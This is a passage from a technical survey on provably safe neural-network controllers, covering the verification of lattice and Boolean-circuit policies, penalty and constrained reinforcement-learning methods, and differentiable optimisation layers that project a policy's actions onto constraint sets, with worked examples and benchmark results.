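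The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. With two state variables, each pair of functions is equal along a line. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and 45 lines cut the plane into at most 1,036 regions. The policy is linear in each region, so if the plant is linear too, a verifier can compute the next states exactly. With N functions and n state variables, the number of regions grows roughly as N^(2n)/n!, which is polynomial in N for fixed n.

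Ferlez and Shoukry prove on this basis that, for a fixed number n of state variables, a verifier can find the tightest box around the next states in polynomial time. The time grows as N^(2n+3) multiplied by the time for one linear program, so the first factor is N^7 for two state variables and N^27 for twelve. If the verifier computes the exact set instead of a box, one of the exponents doubles with every additional state variable. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness of verification, because the hardness proofs need a new input for every variable in the logical formula.

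The theorem also assumes a linear plant in discrete time and covers a single step from one convex, flat-sided set. The exact set after that step can consist of many pieces, and the next step can split each of them again. Enclosing the set in a box after each step avoids this growth but introduces wrapping error. A lattice also needs a separate linear function for every distinct linear piece of the policy. A deep network can have far more pieces than neurons, so the equivalent lattice may be enormous.

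In tests on linear plants, Ferlez and Shoukry's tool was up to 5,000 times faster than NNV, and its boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. Both tools analysed the same lattice networks, so the results show the advantage of an algorithm that exploits the lattice structure, but not whether lattice policies control a plant as well as ordinary ones.

### Boolean circuits, and repair after a failed proof

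*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes policies that use lookup tables instead of weighted sums and are designed for small, low-power chips. The policy turns each sensor reading into 63 bits by comparing it with 63 fixed thresholds. The bits then pass through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables, where each table reads six bits and outputs one. For each action, the policy counts the 1s in a group of output bits and looks up the command for that count. Training determines the tables' entries and which bits they read.

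The trained policy is exactly a Boolean circuit. Its thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the action is constant within each cell. A verifier can split its boxes along the cell boundaries and run the circuit once per cell, so the policy adds no relaxation error, although the plant and the boxes still do.

This structure also makes it possible to repair a policy after a failed proof. Changing only the last action before a violation often isn't enough. When the cart started from rest at −5, for example, the push that made the violation unavoidable came five steps before the cart passed the wall. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, ReachECO, that searches backwards for the right moment to intervene.

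ReachECO starts with an ordinary forward analysis. When a box of states may lead to a bad state, it tries other actions for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for actions that are safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Each cell can have only one action, but different failures may require different ones, so a constraint solver looks for actions that satisfy all the requirements found so far and stay close to the original policy. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. Once the proof succeeds, ReachECO adds the new actions to the circuit as a patch that leaves every other cell unchanged.

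Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a verified policy or with "unknown". It finds a repair that the forward analysis can verify if the actions it tries include one and the constraint solver doesn't run out of time.

They tested ReachECO on nine policies for three systems, and all nine passed verification in the end:

- In adaptive cruise control, a car must not hit the one in front. The five policies crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs before repair. Afterwards they were provably safe for unlimited time, from about 96% of the starting states in the chosen range from which braking can still prevent a crash.
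- Spacecraft docking has the same plant and speed limit as the competition benchmark that no tool could solve. ReachECO verified three policies from a larger starting set, and until the spacecraft docks, which takes over 850 steps instead of the competition's 40. One policy needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells, and the third in 3,309 out of about 690 million. The runs took between 15 and 65 minutes.
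- In a driving task based on the navigation benchmark, a single policy had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The simulated runs hardly ever visit some of these cells, so the repair may have removed a rare crash or only a false alarm caused by loose bounds.

The docking result shows that the plant was not the only reason the competition's tools failed. Kresse and colleagues used a different verifier as well as different policies, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. None of the three systems has more than four state variables.

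For cruise control, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the policy's output in 8% of states. Repeatedly retraining the same kind of policy on its failures also led to a proof, but took 25 seconds and changed the output in 97% of states. All the methods compared were given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

### What it costs

The effect on performance varies. The most robust set-trained policy for the vertical quadrotor flew more slowly and reached its goal later than the ordinary one. Wendl and colleagues also found that set-trained policies can do worse than ordinary ones when sensor errors are small or absent.

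Kresse and Lampert compared their circuits with ordinary networks on five simulated robots, and the circuits did about as well on four of them. On the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the circuits scored 7,500 and the ordinary networks 11,500, because the robot ran more slowly under the circuits' control. A much larger circuit, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, scored 10,300. Kresse and Lampert did not verify the policies.

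Repairing a policy doesn't always reduce its performance. In cruise control, repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because each crash loses 2,000 points. The repaired docking policies scored between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the competition's unverified network.

In Wendl and colleagues' measurements, set-based training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, or 4 to 5 times as long when the critic also worked with sets. That seems a modest increase if the policy could not be verified otherwise. Weightless controllers need only two or three clock cycles per action, but training them takes a lot of computation. Learning the connections between the two layers of the large HalfCheetah circuit would have required 1.6 billion parameters, so Kresse and Lampert fixed those connections at random.

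The methods also differ in what the designer must know before training. Chaudhury and colleagues write the goal and the obstacles into the loss. If an obstacle moves, the policy needs a new proof and perhaps new training, although tight boxes make the new check quick. The loss only penalises violations of the requirements, and they acknowledge that training can end with a policy that violates the specification. Set-based training needs a reward function and a size for the sensor errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will pass verification either.

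ReachECO needs the specification only after training, but it relies on other knowledge about the task. For cruise control with starting distances of up to 30 metres, it took 163 seconds on average when given only the rule that the cars must not touch, and 3 seconds when also given the states from which a crash is unavoidable. With distances of up to 100 metres, searching through eleven possible actions became infeasible, so ReachECO needed either those states or a restriction to full braking.

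## Hard constraints, and why penalties do not secure them

Any training method that only penalises violations, like that of Chaudhury and colleagues, can end with a policy that still commits them.

A *hard constraint* is a condition that must hold at every step of every run, from every allowed starting state. For the cart, it is

p(t) ≤ 10 for every t.

A single step past the wall breaks it. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, distinguish hard constraints from probabilistic ones, which hold with at least a stated probability, and from soft ones, which training merely encourages. In practice, one of three weaker things often takes the place of a hard constraint:

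- A *penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows with the violation. It doesn't set any limit.
- A *limit on expected cost* assigns a cost to each violation and requires the average total per run to stay within a budget.
- A *bound on the probability of violation* requires, for example, that at least 99% of runs contain no violation.

Suppose a constraint allows an average of at most 0.1 steps past the wall per run. A policy that crosses the wall for one step in one run out of ten meets this limit. So does a policy that crosses it in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 100 steps. If the constraint instead limited the probability of crossing the wall during a run to 1%, only the second policy would meet it.

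Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* how the expected number of unsafe steps relates to the probability of a violation. If the expected number is at most δ, so is the probability, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. The converse is false, since the policy that rarely crosses violates the constraint in 0.1% of runs but averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that limiting the expected cost to zero does ensure that violations have probability zero.

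### Limits on actions and limits on states

An action constraint requires the policy to choose from a set of allowed actions, which may depend on the current state. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) defines action-constrained reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning in which the policy must meet this requirement at every time step.

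A state constraint such as p ≤ 10 limits the states that actions lead to, and a push changes the cart's position only after two steps. The control envelope from the section on unlimited time turned this constraint into an action constraint.

### A penalty with a violation at its optimum

Take a single state in which the task favours the action u = 2 but the limit is u ≤ 1. With a squared penalty of weight w, training minimises

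(u − 2)² + w·max(0, u − 1)².

Above the limit, the slope of this function is 2(u − 2) + 2w(u − 1), which is zero at

u = (2 + w)/(1 + w) = 1 + 1/(1 + w).

A weight of w = 9 gives u = 1.1, and w = 99 gives u = 1.01. The result exceeds 1 for every finite w. At u = 1 the task term has a slope of −2 and the penalty has a slope of zero, so going slightly over the limit always lowers the total.

Very large weights make the violation tiny, but they also slow training. Gradient descent on this function becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 1/(1 + w). If it starts at u = 0 with a step size just below this threshold, it needs about 4 steps to reach the limit when w = 9 and about 350 when w = 999. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) describes the same problem in neural networks, where small violations often require weights so large that optimisation becomes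 numerically troublesome.

There are two ways to remove the error in this example. One is to add a safety margin. If the penalty starts at 0.9 instead of 1, any weight of at least 10 gives u ≤ 1. The other is to leave out the square and minimise

(u − 2)² + w·max(0, u − 1).

The slope of this penalty jumps from 0 to w at the limit. If w is at least 2, the penalty outweighs the task term there, and the minimum is exactly u = 1. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty*. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) identifies the kink at the boundary as the reason a finite weight is enough.

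The weight still has to be large enough. If the task favoured u = 5, the penalty would have to outweigh a slope of −8, so w would have to be at least 8. The slope varies across the many states a policy encounters, and the designer doesn't know the steepest slope in advance.

### States that training does not visit

An exact penalty solves the optimisation problem only for the states that appear in the loss. Training uses a finite sample of states, and the penalty is zero once the policy obeys the limit on that sample. Suppose the policy's output u must not exceed 1, the sampled states x all lie between 0 and 1, and training finds the policy u = x. The policy obeys the limit at every sampled state, so the penalty is zero, whatever its weight or form. But at x = 1.5 the policy outputs 1.5, which exceeds the limit.

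Violations can also occur between sampled states. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a network that had to learn a non-decreasing function. The penalty fell to zero at the points where training checked the slope, but the network's output still decreased between them.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, trained networks to fit a function whose values had to avoid certain regions. The 50 training inputs lay between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test inputs between −2 and 2. The largest test violation averaged 3.70 with a squared penalty and 3.16 without one, so the penalty didn't help over the wider range.

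The penalty did help in the control experiment, where a unicycle had to avoid two obstacles. The constraint was a barrier condition on the action, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. The penalty reduced the largest violation, added up over a run, from 158 to 6.9. A squared penalty can leave a violation even in the states used for training, so the remaining violation doesn't necessarily come from unseen states.

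### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of stating a limit separately from the reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, d is the budget, E is the average over runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Bouvier and colleagues class this limit on expected cost as a soft constraint.

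The simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, but a suitable weight can be hard to find. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tests this method on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower safe area. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

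Sometimes no fixed weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If ε is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. A fixed weight c changes the problem to minimising cos x + c·sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst value of cos x. This argument applies to weighted sums that penalise the constrained quantity even when it is within the limit, but not to penalties that act only on violations, like the two above.

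*Lagrangian* methods adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it otherwise. Ramirez and colleagues compared them with fixed weights on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes for updating the weight.

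Lagrangian methods may exceed the budget for much of training. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, was an early attempt to stay close to the budget throughout. Each update looks for the largest estimated gain in reward, subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must stay within the budget, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. A number δ limits the average difference between their action probabilities (the KL divergence). Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

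J(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state.

The theorem bounds an average over runs and allows that average to exceed the budget. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowed excess is 1,400ε. If each step costs either 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 0.07. The theorem also assumes an exact update, whereas the practical algorithm uses approximations and estimates from sampled runs. It sometimes exceeds the budget and then needs a recovery step aimed solely at reducing the cost.

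In the experiments, CPO did better than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained three kinds of simulated robot and report that CPO "approximately" enforced the limits in every task. In the two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. But if the limit is above zero, a policy whose cost is at the limit still enters unsafe states. In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state to the cost, to guard against the algorithm's approximation errors.

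### Recent violation rates

Wagner and colleagues tested eleven methods with a cost budget of zero on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. For five of these methods, the table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one violation. In the Goal tasks, a robot must reach targets without entering hazards. In Car Circle, it must stay within a boundary, and in Hopper Velocity, it must obey a speed limit. The last column gives the average reward in Point Goal.

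| Method | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity | Point Goal | Car Goal | Reward, Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1% | 0% | 32% | 34% | 2.4 |
| CPO | 1% | 0% | 14% | 18% | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 3% | 0% | 12% | 11% | −2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14% | 42% | 53% | 55% | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 4% | 0% | 66% | 73% | 6.5 |

SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method, requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. C-TRPO and FOCOPS are later methods related to CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight.

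Several methods had almost no violations on the easier tasks. On the Goal tasks, even the safest method broke the constraint in about one episode in nine, and its negative reward means it was also failing at the task. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods. They recommend additional safeguards when such a policy is deployed. The policies also chose their actions partly at random, which may account for some violations. When the budget was raised from 0 to 15, the older methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

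Other benchmarks define "safe" more loosely. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. In tasks where each violating step costs 1, such a policy may break the constraint more than twenty times per episode. They trained each method on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Policies trained with a fixed penalty stayed below the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian policies did so on seven, eight and eight, but their rewards were low.

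Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and performed about as well. However, the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. Their method comes with probabilistic guarantees, but the experiments didn't meet all the assumptions those guarantees rely on.

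### What ordinary outputs can enforce

Some hard constraints on actions need no penalty because the last layer of the network can enforce them, as clipping does for the cart's limit on u. The function tanh maps any number z to a value between −1 and 1, so an output of m·tanh(z) always stays between −m and m. If each action is computed this way, the actions stay in a fixed box. *Softmax* turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, which together give a point on a *simplex*. A policy can use softmax to divide a fixed amount of power among several motors.

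The box can also move from one step to the next. A robot arm's motors limit how far each joint can turn in one step, so each joint's range of allowed positions depends on its current position. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) recomputes this range for each joint at every step and squashes the network's output into it.

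A moving range would even have kept the cart off the wall. Solving the envelope condition for u gives

u ≤ √(2(10 − p − v)) − v − ½.

The push that caused the crash was u = 1, at position −2 and speed 3, where this upper limit is 0.74. If the policy squashes its output at every step into the range from −1 to the smaller of 1 and this limit, a cart that starts from any state in the envelope never passes 10.

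This works because the cart has only one action, and its allowed values form an interval. With two or more actions, a limit can *couple* them, so that the allowed range of one action depends on the value of another. Squashing each action separately cannot enforce an upper bound on a weighted sum of actions, as *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) notes.

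Suppose two motors each accept a power between 0 and 1, and the battery can supply a total of b, which falls as the battery drains. When b is 1.2, squashing each network output into the range from 0 to 1 still allows a total of up to 2. Limiting each motor to 0.6 is safe but rules out 47% of the allowed combinations, including full power for one motor and 0.2 for the other. A softmax can divide the 1.2 between the two motors and unused power. This keeps the total within the battery's limit but can give one motor almost 1.2, more than it accepts.

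A designer could handle this case with a formula that squashes both outputs into the range from 0 to 1 and, if their total exceeds b, scales both down by the same factor. But this no longer works if the second motor also needs at least 0.5. With b = 1.2, the formula would scale outputs of 1 and 0.5 down to 0.8 and 0.4, although 0.7 and 0.5 would satisfy every limit. A more general approach is to calculate the allowed action nearest to the network's output.

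## How an optimisation layer enforces constraints

Finding the nearest allowed action means solving a small optimisation problem. For example, when the network outputs (1, 0.5) for the two motors, the nearest allowed action is (0.7, 0.5). With an optimisation layer, the network computes some of the numbers that define this problem, a solver solves it, and the policy outputs the solution as its action.

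### The nearest allowed action

Let û be the action that the network proposes in state x. The layer outputs the vector u that solves

minimise ½‖u − û‖² subject to A(x)u ≤ b(x).

Each row of the matrix A(x), with the matching entry of b(x), expresses one limit. The battery's limit is the row (1, 1) with the entry 1.2. The second motor's minimum is the row (0, −1) with the entry −0.5, because u₂ ≥ 0.5 is the same as −u₂ ≤ −0.5. If û satisfies every limit, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the closest action that satisfies them all, which is the *projection* of û onto the allowed set. Finding this action is a *quadratic program* (QP), a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

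The limits must be linear in the action, but they can depend on the state in any way. The cart's upper limit on u is a complicated function of position and speed, but in any given state it is a single number, so it fits the form u ≤ b(x). Because the cart has only one action, projecting it onto the allowed range is the same as clipping it.

The network's weights affect only û, and the solution satisfies the constraints for any û, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. The actions therefore obey these limits without any need to verify the network, and a larger network is no harder to constrain. The layer needs at least one allowed action to exist in the current state.

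Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, introduced a more general layer, which solves

minimise ½uᵀQu + qᵀu subject to Au ≤ b and Cu = d.

The projection is the special case where Q is the identity matrix, q = −û and there are no equality constraints. In OptNet, any of these matrices and vectors can come from the previous layer or be learned in training. A designer who wants a guarantee has to specify A, b, C and d directly, because a network that can change the limits can also loosen them. The network can safely set Q and q as long as the problem still has a solution. If u represents several future actions instead of one, the same form can express a short plan, as in model predictive control.

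### The optimality conditions

Training has to know how the output u changes when û changes. There is usually no formula for u, but u always satisfies a set of equations and inequalities known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For the projection they are

u − û + Aᵀλ = 0,

Au ≤ b and λ ≥ 0,

λᵢ(Aᵢu − bᵢ) = 0 for every limit i.

The vector λ contains one *multiplier* per limit. In the first line, the step from û to u is a sum of vectors, each perpendicular to one limit and scaled by its multiplier λᵢ. The last line makes λᵢ zero unless limit i is *active*, meaning that u lies exactly on it.

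If the proposal is û = (2, 1) and the only limit is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2, the proposal exceeds the limit by 1. The first condition gives u = (2 − λ, 1 − λ). These two numbers must add up to 2, so λ = 0.5 and the output is (1.5, 0.5).

### Differentiating the solution

Suppose û changes by a tiny amount dû. The new solution has to satisfy the KKT conditions too, so the changes du and dλ must keep the equations true:

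du + Aᵀdλ = dû,

λᵢAᵢdu + (Aᵢu − bᵢ)dλᵢ = 0 for every limit i.

These equations are linear in the unknowns du and dλ, with coefficient matrix K. By the *implicit function theorem*, if K is invertible, then u is a differentiable function of û near this point, and solving the linear system gives its derivative.

In the example the system is

du₁ + dλ = dû₁,

du₂ + dλ = dû₂,

0.5(du₁ + du₂) = 0.

Its solution is du₁ = 0.5dû₁ − 0.5dû₂ and du₂ = −0.5dû₁ + 0.5dû₂. The coefficients are the derivatives, and the matrix of these coefficients, the *Jacobian*, has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Raising û₁ by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05, which keeps the total at 2.

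Training doesn't need the whole Jacobian. Neural networks learn by *backpropagation*, which starts with the gradient of the loss at the output and passes it back layer by layer. If g is the gradient with respect to u, the backward pass through the layer solves one linear system,

Kᵀw = (g, 0),

and the first part of w is the gradient with respect to û. A few more multiplications give the gradients for Q, q, A and b, if the network computes those as well.

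### Sudoku, solver costs and general convex problems

Amos and Kolter tested OptNet on a small version of Sudoku with a 4 × 4 grid. They trained a layer on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without including the rules. The layer solved almost all of 1,000 new puzzles, while a convolutional network fitted the training puzzles but did badly on new ones. This is good evidence that a layer can learn constraints from data. A safety layer instead enforces constraints that are known beforehand and must not change.

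The computation needed to solve a QP exactly grows with the cube of the number of variables and constraints. Each training step also involves solving a whole batch of problems, whereas standard solvers work on one at a time. Amos and Kolter therefore wrote qpth, a solver that handles a batch in parallel on a graphics processor. It solved 128 problems in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. The backward pass adds little computation because it reuses the matrix factorisation from the solver.

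Early layers accepted problems only in standard forms, and converting a problem by hand was slow and easy to get wrong. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) automated the conversion in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*. The user writes the problem in ordinary mathematical notation. The software translates it into a *cone program*, a standard form that covers QPs and many other convex problems, then solves it and recovers the answer to the original problem.

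The software also has to differentiate the translation. Agrawal and colleagues made this easy by restricting how a problem may use its *parameters*, the numbers the network supplies. For example, the user can't multiply two parameters, but can get the same effect by adding a variable constrained to equal one of them. Under these rules, translating new parameter values takes a single multiplication by a sparse matrix, and differentiating that step takes a multiplication by the matrix's transpose. For the cone program, they use implicit differentiation, which needs only the final solution and so works with any solver. Their package, cvxpylayers, was about as fast as qpth on QPs.

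### Lost gradients

The Jacobian in the example maps any vector of the form (c, c) to zero. Suppose the best action is (1, 0), which is well within the limit, and the loss is half the squared distance from it. At the output (1.5, 0.5), the gradient of the loss is (0.5, 0.5). Backpropagating through the layer turns this into (0, 0), so training leaves û at (2, 1), although a better action is available.

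This happens because many proposals lead to the same action. The proposals (2, 1), (3, 2) and (10, 9) all project to (1.5, 0.5), so a small step from one towards another does not change the action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

Losing the gradient signal doesn't always matter. If the best action were (3, 2), the gradient at (1.5, 0.5) would be (−1.5, −1.5), which also disappears. But (1.5, 0.5) is the closest allowed action to (3, 2), so there is nothing left to learn. Losing the signal does harm when better actions lie inside the allowed set.

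The network loses more of its training signal as more limits become active. Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) prove in *You Shall Pass* that the derivative of the solution is zero in every direction perpendicular to an active limit. In the two-motor example, both the battery's limit and the second motor's minimum are active at (0.7, 0.5). The directions perpendicular to these limits span both dimensions, so the Jacobian is zero and the network receives no signal. If 0.6 for each motor worked better, training could not discover it from this state.

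### Recovering the signal

The simplest remedy adds a multiple of ‖û − u‖² to the training loss, which pulls the proposal towards the allowed set. In the example, it pulls û from (2, 1) towards (1.5, 0.5). Veviurko and colleagues expect this pull to eventually move the output inside the set, while Markgraf and colleagues argue that it can move the output only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues are right for a single state and small gradient steps, because the pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance, so û approaches the boundary without reaching it. But a real network uses the same weights for many states, so updates made for other states can move û across the boundary, after which the ordinary gradient determines its updates.

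Markgraf and colleagues propose a stronger version for reinforcement learning, in which an extra critic estimates the total of all the corrections the optimisation layer will make after a given proposal. The policy learns to reduce this estimate as well as to increase the reward. Because the estimate covers later steps, it can be lower for a proposal well inside the allowed set than for one on its edge.

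Veviurko and colleagues deal with corners by *local smoothing*. The forward pass still uses the true limits. In the backward pass, they replace the allowed set with a ball that touches it at u, on the side away from û. A ball has no corners, so the gradient loses only its component along the direction from u to û.

For the two motors, û − u is (0.3, 0). If the best action is (0.6, 0.6), the gradient at (0.7, 0.5) is (0.1, −0.1), and smoothing turns it into (0, −0.1) instead of zero. Training then raises the proposal for the second motor. After enough steps, the second motor's minimum stops being active, and the output can move along the battery's limit to (0.6, 0.6). Veviurko and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind never makes the result worse. They add the distance term to handle the one direction still missing.

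They tested the method on investment problems, in which a network predicts unknown quantities and a solver then chooses a portfolio. In one test, differentiating the original problem exactly gave a normalised regret (the shortfall from the best possible decision) of 0.83. Replacing the problem with a projection reduced this to 0.51, and adding smoothing reduced it to 0.44. The projection also cut training time from 7,965 seconds to 762, and smoothing added only 39. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simpler layer, although the smoothed version performed best in all their nonlinear tests. In the related quadratic problems, the gradients shrank rapidly during training for both exact methods, which supports their explanation.

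### Where the active limits change

At û = (1, 1), the proposal lies exactly on the limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. If it moves inwards, the layer returns it unchanged and the Jacobian is the identity, while if it moves outwards, the Jacobian is the one from the worked example. The layer therefore has no derivative at this point. The equations don't give one either, because the limit is active but λ = 0, so the last row of K contains only zeros and K is not invertible.

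Such points are rare among randomly chosen proposals, and Veviurko and colleagues consider them rare enough to neglect. But the distance penalty pulls proposals towards these points, and K becomes nearly singular close to them. Redundant limits can also make K singular, even where the projection is smooth. If a designer lists the same limit twice, for example, the solver can divide the push between the two copies in any proportion. When K can't be inverted, cvxpylayers uses a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

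Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, give a rule that works at every point. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the active rows of A, together with the rows of any equations. The backward pass uses

J = I − H(HᵀH)⁺Hᵀ,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when some limits are redundant. The rule needs to know only which limits are active, not their multipliers. At û = (1, 1) it gives the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

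This J belongs to a set of matrices called the *HS-Jacobian*, which at that point also contains the identity. Yang and colleagues prove that the HS-Jacobian is a *conservative mapping*, which means that along any reasonably smooth path, every matrix in the set gives the correct change in the output, except at moments too few to affect the total. In the example, a path that crosses the limit is on it only for an instant. A path that runs along the limit moves in the direction (1, −1), which both matrices leave unchanged. Conservative mappings obey a chain rule, so backpropagation remains valid when the layer is combined with ReLU neurons, which also have a kink at zero.

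They use this to prove a convergence result for Adam, the most common training algorithm. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the weights stay bounded, then with probability 1 the loss converges, and every point that the weights keep returning to is a *critical point*, where the generalised gradient can be zero. The proof covers linear constraints and training on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the data change with the policy, so the theorem does not apply directly. It also does not solve the problem of lost gradients. For example, if the best action is (1, 0) and û is stuck at (2, 1), the gradient is zero, so this is a critical point too.

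None of the experiments concerned control. In one, a network divided investments among 493 stocks under linear constraints. Training with the HS-Jacobian produced a lower loss and much smaller constraint violations than LinSATNet, a method that approximates the projection in repeated steps. In an image classifier, the exact projection needed 64 gigabytes of memory and gave slightly higher accuracy than an approximation with 20 iterations, which needed 72 gigabytes.

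### A robot arm that learns behind a projection

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) made the first prominent use of a projection layer in robotics. In *OptLayer*, they trained a six-joint industrial arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They had first tried penalties on a simulated two-joint arm. The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle with a penalty of 20 per collision, and it learned to stay near its starting position when the penalty was 1,000. It earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200, but collided half as often with the higher one.

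For the six-joint arm, the QP contained 36 limits on joint positions, speeds and torques, and 20 on collisions. A collision limit applies once the distance d between a part of the arm and an obstacle falls below a threshold D. It restricts the rate at which the distance can change:

rate of change of d ≥ −ξ(d − m)/(D − m).

Here m is a smaller safety distance and ξ is a positive constant. The allowed speed of approach falls to zero as d falls to m, and below m the arm has to move away. For a given arm position, this limit is a linear constraint on the joint movements.

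Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training in simulation, each over 7,000 episodes:

| Actions executed | Actions the network learned from | Episodes to reach a reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | never reached | – |
| Corrected | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided when the layer corrected its actions. Without the layer, it learned to reach the target but kept hitting the obstacle. The layer added 4 milliseconds to each 60-millisecond step.

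Learning only from corrected actions failed, probably because they were too different from anything the policy would have proposed. The most successful version updated the network twice, first on the proposed actions, with a reward reduced in proportion to their constraint violations, and then on the corrected actions, with the full reward.

On the real arm, the policy trained without the layer reached its target but knocked over a balloon in the way. The policy trained and run with the layer reached the target without touching the balloon, and could also follow a target on a toy train. In a final test, the arm learned a simple reaching task from scratch next to a cake and didn't touch the cake in six hours of training. The guarantee depends on the camera that locates the obstacle, which Pham and colleagues name as a limitation.

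None of the four methods passed gradients through the layer, although it was differentiable. The experiment therefore shows the value of projecting actions during training, but it does not show whether differentiating the projection helps.

### Projecting during training or only afterwards

It would be simpler to train an ordinary policy and add the projection when training is over. The constraints would hold just as firmly, but the actions might be worse, because the nearest allowed action isn't always the best one. Suppose the loss is

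(u₁ − 2)² + 9(u₂ − 1)²

and the limit is again u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. Ordinary training leads to the proposal (2, 1), which has zero loss but breaks the limit. Projecting it gives (1.5, 0.5), with a loss of 2.5. If training differentiates through the layer instead, the gradient at (1.5, 0.5) is (−1, −9), and the layer turns it into (4, −4). Gradient descent then lowers û₁ and raises û₂ until the proposal is (1.6, 1.4). Its projection is (1.1, 0.9), with a loss of 0.9, the lowest that any allowed action can achieve.

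In a closed loop, corrected actions can also take the machine to states it never visited in training, where the policy may perform badly even though it obeys the limits.

Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, measured the effect outside control, on six artificial problems with a known best value of zero. The problems have nonlinear constraints, so they project in several linearised steps. A network trained with adaptive penalties and corrected only afterwards satisfied the constraints almost perfectly, but they describe its objective values as very poor overall. On the simplest problem, however, it averaged 0.07, close to the 0.03 of their own method, which takes the projection into account during training. Results varied between runs by more than this difference. SnareNet, another method that trains with the projection, averaged 0.78 on the same problem, so including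 the projection in training does not ensure a good result.

One method takes a single projection step during training and doesn't backpropagate through it. It adjusts the penalties on the network's raw output according to how far the step moves that output and how much constraint violation remains. On a power-grid problem, it trained 2.5 times as fast as DC3, an established method that backpropagates through its corrections. So although training apparently has to account for the projection, it doesn't always need gradients through it.

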